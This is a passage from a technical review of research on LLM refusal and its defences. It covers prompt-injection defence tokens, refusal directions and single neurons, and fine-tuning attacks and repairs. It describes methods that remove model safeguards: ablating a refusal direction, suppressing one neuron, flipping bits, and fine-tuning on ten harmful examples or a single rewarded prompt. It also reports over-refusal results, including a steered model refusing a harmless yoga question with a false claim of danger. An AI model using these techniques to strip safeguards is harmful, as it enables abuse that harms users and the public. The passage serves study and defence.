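Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did run such a test in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, but on a defence against a different problem. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. The user means no harm, but the model may follow the hidden instructions. The defence places five extra tokens before everything else the model reads.

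These tokens don't correspond to any words. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, about 4,000 in the models here. For ordinary tokens, these numbers are part of the model's weights. Chen and colleagues added five new lists, started them at random values and adjusted only those roughly 20,000 numbers. In half of the training examples, the material contained an injected instruction. The target was always the unprotected model's answer to the clean version, and this trained the new tokens to cancel the effect of the injection and change little else. Training took an hour on four graphics processors. The new tokens' numbers ended up about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, which suggests that no written sentence could have the same effect. A written warning to ignore instructions in the material reduced successful injections on Llama-3-8B only from 51% to 35%.

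The researchers compared the five tokens with three defences that retrain the model's weights or add new ones. In the table, ordinary attacks use hand-written injections. In optimised attacks, a program with full access to the model and the five tokens searches for the most effective text. An attack succeeded if the reply began with a word the attacker had chosen.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Five tokens | Trained defences |
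|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 51.4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Optimised | 94.7% | 37.5% | 1.9–4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 69.2% | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Optimised | 96.2% | 24.6% | 1.0–17.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | Ordinary | 84.6% | 4.8% | 0–1.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | Optimised | 94.2% | 59.4% | 48.8–81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 93.3% | 1.0% | 0–1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Optimised | 95.7% | 73.6% | 46.2–65.4% |

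The five tokens do nearly as well as retraining against ordinary attacks, but much worse against optimised attacks on the two Llama models. On the other two models, every defence fails often, and the five tokens beat two of the three trained defences on Falcon3. Training more of the model therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a determined attacker.

In a test where models call outside services, the tokens cut the success rate of injections from 30% to 3% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 24% to 16% on Qwen2.5. Their position also matters, since tokens trained for the end of the input instead blocked every ordinary attack on Llama-3.1-8B but ruined its answers.

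A developer working only with trusted material can leave the tokens out and use the original model unchanged, which retraining does not allow. The defence does not address harmful requests from users themselves, and Chen and colleagues do not offer it for that purpose.

### Reminders and decisions before the reply

A reasoning model's early thinking mostly determines whether it refuses, even though it writes many more tokens before it answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* finds signs of the outcome as early as the first thinking token. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at that token. Given one request that the model would go on to refuse and one that it would answer, the probe ranked the two correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself predicted very little.

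Several defences add short safety reminders to a model's thinking, meant to make it reconsider. The table shows the effect of one that adds them where the model seems uncertain. The models answered so many of the harmful requests partly because the requests came from difficult test sets.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% |
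| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% |

These figures show whether a reminder helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only makes it more cautious. With Olmo, the reminders eliminated 54% of the harmful answers and 30% of the answers to harmless requests, so they did help to some extent. With Phi-4, they eliminated 30% of the harmful answers and 52% of the answers to harmless requests, so a provider would have little reason to use them with that model.

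The researchers also counted how often the thinking switched between leaning towards an answer and towards a refusal. With Olmo, all three kinds of reminder they tested cut these switches by more than 60%, including the few switches that affected the outcome. The reminders seem to work much like "I apologize" does on a base model, by giving the model cautious text to continue. Training on examples of careful reasoning mostly produced similar trade-offs. One such method lowered Qwen3-8B's harmful answers from 87% to 31% but raised its over-refusal from 6% to 45%.

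Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short stretch of text decides the reply and try to improve the decision made there. Before each reply, their model writes one line about what the user really wants and another about whether it will comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning then rewards the right decision in the last turn of a conversation. In one version, a simple rule can check the decision because the researchers know which training conversations are harmful. In a second version, another model judges the reply.

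The researchers tested the method on attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Llama-3.1-8B originally gave safe replies 60% of the time. Instructions to write the two lines raised this to between 61% and 66%, and training raised it to between 90% and 93%. Training raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 46% to between 88% and 93%. The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but on one test of harmless requests Llama's refusals rose from 30% to at least 50%, and Qwen's from 16% to at least 43%. The reminders led to the same kind of over-refusal.

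Ma and colleagues also measured where training had changed the model. The trained and untrained versions diverged across the positions where the assessment would normally appear, with the difference peaking near the decision and then fading. However, the measurement used the original model's ordinary reply, which contains neither of the two lines, so these positions match the assessment only approximately.

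Their direct interventions are better evidence. When they forced the decision to "refuse", even the untrained model always gave a safe reply. When they forced it to "comply", the untrained model mostly complied, while the trained one stayed much safer. Removing the decision line from the method did far more damage than removing the assessment. Training therefore strengthens the reply as well as the decision, but most of the protection still depends on the short decision line.

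### Who controls the tokens

Someone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its replies, skip the inserted markers and overwrite the decision line. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method can't protect a model in this situation and recommend it for providers' servers. Recovery training stays in the weights, but it is fragile. On the Gemma model, 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. In Ma and colleagues' tests of the decision line, the trained Qwen3-8B was hardly safer than the untrained version once they had added enough harmful text after a forced refusal.

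A provider is in a much stronger position. It can reject requests that contain the start of a reply, as Anthropic now does for some models, which removes the most direct way to control how the reply begins. Users can then influence the opening only through what they ask. Some optimised inputs still get past a retrained model, but checks during the reply can catch these inputs because they examine the answer as well as the request. A few harmful tokens may reach the user before a check stops the reply, but the provider could prevent this by holding back each stretch of text until it passes.

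Control of the decoding matters less with prompt injection. The attack would harm the person running the model, so they have good reason to keep the five tokens in place, even on their own computer. But the attacker can download the same model, and optimised injections generally require the weights. The success rates of 25% to 74% in the table come from attackers who had them. A hosted model's provider can keep both the weights and the five tokens secret.

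## One direction or one neuron that governs refusal

Before a model starts its reply, its activations largely show whether it will refuse the request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in these activations that makes a model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. Later studies found more such directions, and single neurons with a similar effect. Defenders can use these directions and neurons to detect harmful requests or to make a model refuse more often, though the second use easily makes it refuse harmless requests too.

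### The difference between two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded its activations at the marker tokens between the user's message and the reply, averaged them separately for the two sets, and subtracted:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (5, 6) for harmful instructions and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction r is the difference, (3, 4). If a request for a bread recipe has the activations (1, 1), adding r moves them to (4, 5). That is close to the harmful average, so the model will probably refuse.

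Ablation uses only the orientation of r. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the same direction with length 1 is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For activations x, ablation computes

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the direction. For a harmful request at (4, 7), this is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which has no component along r̂. Whatever lies at right angles to the direction stays as it was, so the model can keep most of its other abilities.

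### Thirteen models, in both directions

The researchers tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally answered nearly all of 100 harmless instructions, but refused them when the researchers added the direction. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, one Gemma model declined and justified the refusal with the false claim that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

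Before ablation, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterwards they answered most of them, and a separate safety model classified many of the answers as unsafe. Kazemi and colleagues later repeated the ablation on seven newer models, which then answered 93% of harmful requests on average.

On tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, nearly all the altered models scored within the margin of error of the originals. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test includes topics such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

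The method needs no training and no examples of harmful answers, and applying it to a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5. Anyone with the weights can make the change permanent.

The developer's default instructions, which come before the conversation, made the altered Llama-2-7B much less likely to answer the requests in a second test, but did not do the same for Qwen-7B. The altered Llama model answered 23% of the requests with its instructions in place and 80% without them, while the altered Qwen model answered 79% with them and 75% without. An attacker who can change the weights can also leave such instructions out.

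The direction also helps explain attacks that only change the input. Arditi and colleagues took a small Qwen model and added text to harmful requests that a program had optimised to prevent refusals. Activations along the refusal direction fell to about the level of a harmless request, while random text of the same length did not have this effect. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the added text. The experiment used only one optimised text and one model, so other attacks may work differently.

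### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are harmless but incomplete, impossible or outside their competence. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity,

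cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to zero. Directions for safety and content rules resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing information or missing abilities.

Steering along any of them had much the same effect. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. The table shows how many prompts each model refused after steering, with harmful prompts first.

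| Source of the direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Requests for professional advice | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 96% / 93% | 97% / 93% | 97% / 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

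Most of these figures are so close to 100% that they would hide any difference between the directions. The direction for incomplete requests is more informative because it had a weaker effect on Llama and Qwen, and it hardly distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in those models either. The wording did differ by direction, with the model saying that it was not human, that it didn't understand, or that the request was illegal.

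Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 70% to 87% of refusals in a common pool, while removing the safety direction alone reversed only 2% to 14%. That low range fits poorly with the researchers' own finding that removing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals, and with the 93% in the single-neuron study. The exact figures therefore seem to depend heavily on how researchers compute and test the direction.

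Simple geometry partly explains why steering hides differences between directions that ablation exposes. Suppose two unit-length directions, a and b, have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding two units of b also moves the activations one unit along a, so strong steering along either direction affects both. Ablating b from an activation equal to a leaves a − 0.5b, which still extends 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 units along a. This is only a rough guide to a real model, because later layers are not linear.

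Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to one topic or style. This supports the idea that the 11 directions overlap in the part that makes a model refuse and differ in the part that shapes what it says.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge, and similarly found that the choice of direction influenced the reason a model gave for refusing. Steering raised refusals strongly in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma.

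### A cone of directions

Refusal directions can also be found by training instead of by averaging. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions to cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Using these directions reduced TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average than using the difference of averages. On a test of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, models using the trained directions also refused more of the harmful requests at any given level of over-refusal. How a direction is found therefore matters for defence, even if every direction involves some trade-off.

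The researchers then searched for whole regions of directions that work. They started from several directions b₁ … bₙ at right angles to one another and considered every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero.

These combinations form a cone. A cone built from two starting directions contains every direction in the quarter-circle between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. However, the least effective directions in a cone became weaker as the researchers added dimensions, especially in small models.

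Two directions at right angles to each other don't necessarily work independently. Removing one early in the network also weakened the other in later layers, because those layers mix the activations in non-linear ways. The researchers therefore required that removing either direction leave the other's presence unchanged in every layer. They still found several directions that met this stricter test and affected refusal. In one small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together ended more refusals than removing the original direction did, which suggests that the model has several partly separate mechanisms that produce refusals.

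Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, reconciled much of this by asking how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. A set of directions is enough if adding it produces refusals, removing it ends them, and further directions bring little extra benefit. For safety refusals in two small models, one direction was enough, and three different methods could each calculate a suitable one. For refusals that came from an instruction to decline everything, including questions on topics such as nuclear fusion, even five directions were not enough.

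The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper is therefore true in a limited sense. One direction is enough to control safety refusals in the models tested, but other directions can control them too. That direction also does not cover every reason a model might decline.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues warned that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for the two. They examined harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the user's message, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, but at the last marker token before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Any-Depth Alignment restores refusals by reinserting the same markers,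 which fits the idea that refusal forms there.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two by refusals alone. They appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

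The changed answer is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because a direction that simply favours words of refusal would also produce it. A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked whether answering "No" counts as a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by leading the model to write tokens like "No".

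The distinction helps defenders because the harm signal can remain when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks reduced the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. With a Qwen model, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. That was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two detectors' accuracy was closer across all the attacks.

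Tests in other languages partly support the distinction. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages. In languages such as Hindi and Turkish, a linear probe could pick out harmful requests even though the models often answered them. The signal was too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the probe did little better than chance in the later layers, so a detector of this kind would protect speakers of those languages less.

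Developers could also try to link the harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that does this throughout the request and the reply, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. It also found that attacks suppress both directions before the model starts to write. But Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a detector that relies on it would probably work better against some attacks than others.

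### From directions to single neurons

Steering usually changes thousands of activations at once, but for many ordinary tasks changing a few is enough. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that would make a model perform a task, such as translating a word from English to French or naming a country's capital, without instructions or examples. Across 12 tasks and three models, adjusting between 1 and 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those they considered, was usually enough, and it often worked as well as putting ten examples in the prompt. The best adjustment for one neuron depended on the others, and small sets worked better when spread over several layers.

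Bypassing refusal takes even fewer changes. Suppressing one neuron was enough in each of the seven models that Kazemi and colleagues tested, which have 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and between hundreds of thousands and more than two million neurons of the relevant type. The table compares the two ways of suppressing the neuron with removing the refusal direction. It shows averages over the seven models, and the last two columns give changes in percentage points.

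| Intervention | Attack success, judged by Claude | Attack success, judged by Llama Guard 3 | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, fixed value | 91.7% | 91.9% | −8.8 | −1.2 |
| One neuron, adjusted to the prompt | 90.4% | 90.1% | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Refusal direction removed | 93.1% | 91.6% | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The two judges rank the methods differently, so the small gaps in attack success mean little. The methods differ more clearly in how much they reduce general knowledge. The largest Llama model lost 18 points on MMLU when the change used a fixed value, but only about one point when the change depended on the prompt.

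One neuron can have such a large effect because it adds a fixed direction, scaled by the neuron's value, to the activations that the rest of the network uses. Forcing that value far outside its normal range is therefore a strong form of steering, and the number of neurons changed is a poor measure of an intervention's size. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes limiting both the number of places changed and the total squared size of the changes, and separately checking the effect on unrelated prompts. By that standard, the fixed-value version changes few places but has large side effects.

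One of the Qwen models had three neurons that could each govern refusal on their own. Other neurons influence what a model writes about. In three Qwen models, amplifying a certain neuron made the model bring up suicide in reply to harmless requests, such as one for a poem about the ocean.

*PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing a few bits in a model's stored weights can also remove most of its refusals. It tested ten open-weight models, and each needed between 5 and 25 changed bits.

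### Reading the neuron instead of changing it

Kazemi and colleagues tested how well the neuron detects harmful requests when they are mixed with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table compares the neuron with Llama Guard 3.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
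| Neuron in Qwen3-32B | 77.0% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.4% | 94.9% | 90.2% |

For every 100 harmful requests in the test, the Llama neuron raised about 17 false alarms and Llama Guard raised four or five. The neuron's higher rate may be acceptable if a false alarm only leads to a closer check, but not if it blocks a user.

The comparison slightly favours the neuron, because the researchers report its results at the threshold where it did best. The two are almost equal on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the Llama neuron ranked them correctly 96.9% of the time, and Llama Guard 97.5%. The neurons in the other models scored at least 90%, except the one in the smallest model, which scored 85%. Reading the neuron takes almost no computation, while Llama Guard is a separate model with eight billion parameters.

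The researchers ran the models on 20,000 ordinary texts to see what these neurons respond to. In four Qwen models, the neuron was most active on sexual or age-restricted material. In the larger Llama model, it responded to organised crime, with words such as "conspired". The neurons may therefore track particular kinds of restricted content more than harm in general. If so, a provider would need to test such an alarm on each kind of harm it cares about, since the alarm could be accurate on average but still miss some kinds.

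The signal exists before safety training. In the base versions of four Qwen models, the same neurons largely separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions. In three of these models, the neuron responded to harmful words such as "bomb", but after post-training it responded at the marker tokens just before the reply. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that post-training connects an existing signal to refusal. The base-model test was easier than the one in the table because its harmless instructions did not sound dangerous, so part of the separation may come from topic or vocabulary. The result still fits earlier evidence that post-training mostly draws on what the base model has already learned.

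### Steering only some of the tokens

Steering normally changes the activations at every token, which can make the text repetitive or awkward. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) chose at random whether to steer at each token. They used this method to make two models less abusive, and separately to make the models' text sound more fearful or sad.

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the positions at the same strength per token kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Steering emotions needed more positions, and kept over 75% of the effect at 70% of positions. Steering fewer tokens made a smaller Gemma model's text more fluent and less repetitive. Later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so an unsteered token probably still receives some of the effect.

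Steering fewer tokens saves less than it appears to, because the best strength per token rose as the share of steered tokens fell. Steering random positions also worked better than steering only the opening stretch of a random share of texts, but the comparison is uneven because the other texts received no steering. The experiments did not cover refusal, where the first few tokens matter so much that skipping half of them might do more harm.

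### Whether steering can serve as a guardrail

Adding the refusal direction to every request is not a usable safeguard. Joad and colleagues found that strong steering made models refuse nearly everything, and they conclude that such interventions are "not suitable as principled safety mechanisms". In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) likewise consider indiscriminate steering infeasible in real services because it blocks harmless requests.

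Steering is more practical when applied only to requests that look harmful. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds the refusal direction only if the activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. On 500 harmless and 450 harmful prompts not used to set it up, this method made refusals selective, whereas ordinary steering increased refusals for both groups.

Sheng and colleagues replace the yes-or-no check with a calculation that adjusts the push to each request. They multiply the activations h by a matrix Δ and add the result, scaled by a strength λ:

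h′ = h + λΔh.

They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. In the earlier example, suppose the two numbers are equal for every harmless request, as in (1, 1) and (2, 2). A suitable rule is then

Δh = (h₂ − h₁) × (3, 4).

For the bread recipe at (1, 1), this gives zero, so nothing changes. For the harmful average of (5, 6), it gives (3, 4). In the researchers' tests, the method produced more refusals under attack than earlier steering methods and largely preserved the models' other abilities. It is weakest on harmless requests unlike those used to choose Δ. For example, the rule would add half the refusal direction to a harmless request at (2, 2.5).

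Selective steering therefore depends on how well the system recognises harm, and it over-refuses mainly because the system mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones. A provider with a good detector could block the request instead, but steering lets the model write its own refusal and fit it to the conversation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) extends this by steering the model towards a constructive alternative as well as a refusal.

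Steering may be easier to justify for limiting a model to certain subjects, where a wrong refusal usually does less damage. *Steering to Say No* (2026) tested this use on models that read both images and text. Its method kept refusal rates high for questions outside the permitted subject and consistently low for those within it. Models given a written instruction to play a restricted role instead wrongly refused many permitted questions in some subjects.

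In reasoning models, the decision to refuse depends partly on the model's written thinking. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) took 100 harmful requests that such models refused and steered the models towards answering. Steering had less effect when the original thinking was kept than when the models wrote new thinking while being steered. This new thinking still affected the answer after the researchers switched the steering off. They tested only steering towards answering, but if the same holds for steering towards refusal, a provider would have to intervene before the model starts to think.

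## From one to a hundred training examples

Removing a direction requires access to a model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning can work without either, because some providers will train a private copy of a hosted model on example conversations that a customer uploads. Each example pairs a request with the answer the model should learn to give. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but a handful can undo that training or restore it.

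### From a hundred harmful examples to ten

In 2023, researchers fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples, which removed the safeguards and left the models' other abilities intact. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews this "shadow alignment" study and several similar ones.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten examples, and the model then answered nearly any harmful request. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which charged them less than $0.20 and gave them no access to the model's weights. Their test set, which later studies have reused, contained 330 requests in 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage rules prohibit. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

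A provider that only screens the examples customers upload would miss some attacks. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, which taught a model to put obedience first. After training on them, both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat answered almost any harmful request. A provider therefore has to test the trained model as well.

### A single prompt

*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of training examples to one. The Microsoft researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, two Gemma models, one Llama, four Qwen models, four Mistral models, and three trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used a kind of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to make models more helpful and better behaved (Microsoft, 2026), but they rewarded compliance with a harmful request.

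The prompt asked for a form of disinformation and mentioned no violence, crime or explicit content, but the models became more willing to answer many other kinds of harmful request. On a test with 44 categories of harm, gpt-oss-20b answered 13% of requests before the training and 93% after. The table compares this training with removing the refusal direction from the same model.

| Test of harmful requests | Original model | After training on one prompt | Refusal direction removed |
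|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (44 categories) | 13% | 93% | 70% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 18% |

Removing the direction worked slightly better on three of the five tests, and the training worked much better on the other two. To compare the methods across all the models, Russinovich and colleagues multiplied the attack success rate by the share of general ability a model kept. The training scored 79% on this measure, and removing the direction scored 69%.

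The models' abilities typically stayed within a few percent of their original level. For gpt-oss-20b, the average over six tests rose slightly, with higher scores for general knowledge and common sense, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 69% to 59%.

Training on one prompt is a larger intervention than it sounds. In the 2023 experiments, each example came with a written answer to imitate. The Microsoft prompt had no answer, so the model wrote many and a second model scored them. Those scores carry most of the information about what the model should learn. The result still shows that an attacker doesn't need a collection of harmful material, and that refusals on very different subjects depend on something they share. The researchers suggest that the training suppresses this shared behaviour, which fits the finding that a single direction can control refusals across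 many subjects.

### Harmless examples can do it too

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers also weakened the models' safeguards, though less than harmful examples did. They give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a study aid for high-school students. The company might trust the original safety training and never check whether it survived.

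In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little harmless data this takes. They first gave some models extra safety training to see if it would help. They then either adjusted all of a model's weights or kept them fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights. The table shows attack success rates on the 330 requests.

| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | 100 harmless examples, all weights | 100 harmless examples, adapter | 5,000 harmless examples, adapter |
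|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The alarming figures for adjusting all the weights come from rough training that also damaged the Llama model's general knowledge. The unmodified Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28%, barely better than guessing, after 5,000. A company would probably notice such a large decline and train its model more gently. The Qwen results are stronger evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because the unmodified Qwen model lost only about five points on MMLU while its rate of complying with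 harmful requests rose from 7% to 64%.

A few unusual examples in a harmless dataset can conflict with the safety training, which makes the damage worse but doesn't explain most of it. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama by picking the 100 examples that conflicted least. With one method of picking them, attack success still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples.

The fine-tuned model also hadn't lost the information it needed to refuse. The researchers read out its intermediate layers and found that a signal for refusal still built up, but a signal for compliance overtook it. Starting the reply with an apology reduced attack success from 60% to 2% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 86% to 35% in the one with 256. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the original preference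 for refusing. This is less informative than it sounds, since a model computes its next-token distribution directly from those activations.

The content of the examples seems to matter more than the act of training. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 14,600 questions with harmless human-written answers, then repeated the training with the model's own answers to the same questions. Training on its own answers did far less damage. They also found that chance plays a large part. In the most extreme case, two runs with the same data and settings but different random numbers produced models that answered 73% and 82% of harmful requests. A difference of a few points between two single runs therefore means little.

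Models that people share online show a milder and more uneven effect. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited public models derived from two small originals. On a 100-point safety scale, eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the official instruction-following version. One of the eight was the base model, which had never had that version's safety training, and excluding it reduces the average drop to about 3.1 points. Four Qwen models were no less safe on average than their original, but their over-refusal scores were 20 points worse. Both groups were small and included models that someone had deliberately made unsafe, so they do not show what typical harmless fine-tuning does.

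### One refusal that restores safety

Repairing a model can take as little data as damaging it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, consider a provider that fine-tunes models on customers' data and is responsible for their output. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on 100 harmful examples, then on a single example in which a user makes a general request for help getting around security and the model briefly declines. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered.

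| Model | Starting level | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up slightly safer than they had been at the start, though Mistral still answered about one harmful request in six. The repair also worked after the researchers had used up to 1,000 harmful examples.

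The method preserves the customer's useful training. When Zhang and colleagues taught the Llama model to write database queries, its score on that task rose from 26% to 98%, but its attack success rate also rose, from 1.5% to 18.5%. The refusal example brought the attack rate down to zero and left the task score at 98%. In a similar test on GPT-4.1, a hosted model, the attack rate rose from zero to 12.4%, and the repair returned it to zero. That repair used ten examples because OpenAI's service doesn't accept fewer. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the extra training took about a minute.

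Over-refusal is a more likely side effect. The researchers checked usefulness with database queries, maths problems, conversation summaries, general knowledge and chat. Few such tasks sound dangerous, so a model that had become too cautious could still do well on all of them. In a related experiment, they added the correction directly to the weights and varied its strength. Safety recovered fully at about the natural strength, but at more than 1.2 times that strength the model began to refuse many harmless requests.

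### Why one refusal can stand in for hundreds

The explanation lies in the gradient, which gives the push that a training example exerts on every weight. A model keeps its weights in large matrices, so the gradient for each of these is also a matrix, G. It is always possible to write such a matrix as a sum,

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where every term multiplies a column of numbers u by a row of numbers vᵀ, and the strengths σ run from largest to smallest. A matrix that consists of just one term has rank 1. If a few terms make up nearly the whole matrix, it is approximately low-rank. The share that the first k terms account for is

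(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

With strengths of 3, 1 and 0, for example, the squares are 9, 1 and 0, so the first term accounts for 9/10 of the total. For refusal examples, Zhang and colleagues found that the first 20 terms, out of thousands, accounted for 86% to 95% of the total, depending on the model. Changing the weights along only those 20 terms restored a damaged model to its former level of safety.

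They then compared the gradient of one general refusal with the average gradient over all 256 of their refusals. The main directions of the two gradients had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means that they span the same space. Training on one refusal therefore changes the weights in much the same directions as training on hundreds, which explains why its effect carries over to other subjects.

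Zhang and colleagues also report that these directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training. A simplified case shows why this should be so. Suppose a model can only refuse a harmful request, with probability p, or answer it, with probability 1 − p. Let a score s determine the choice through

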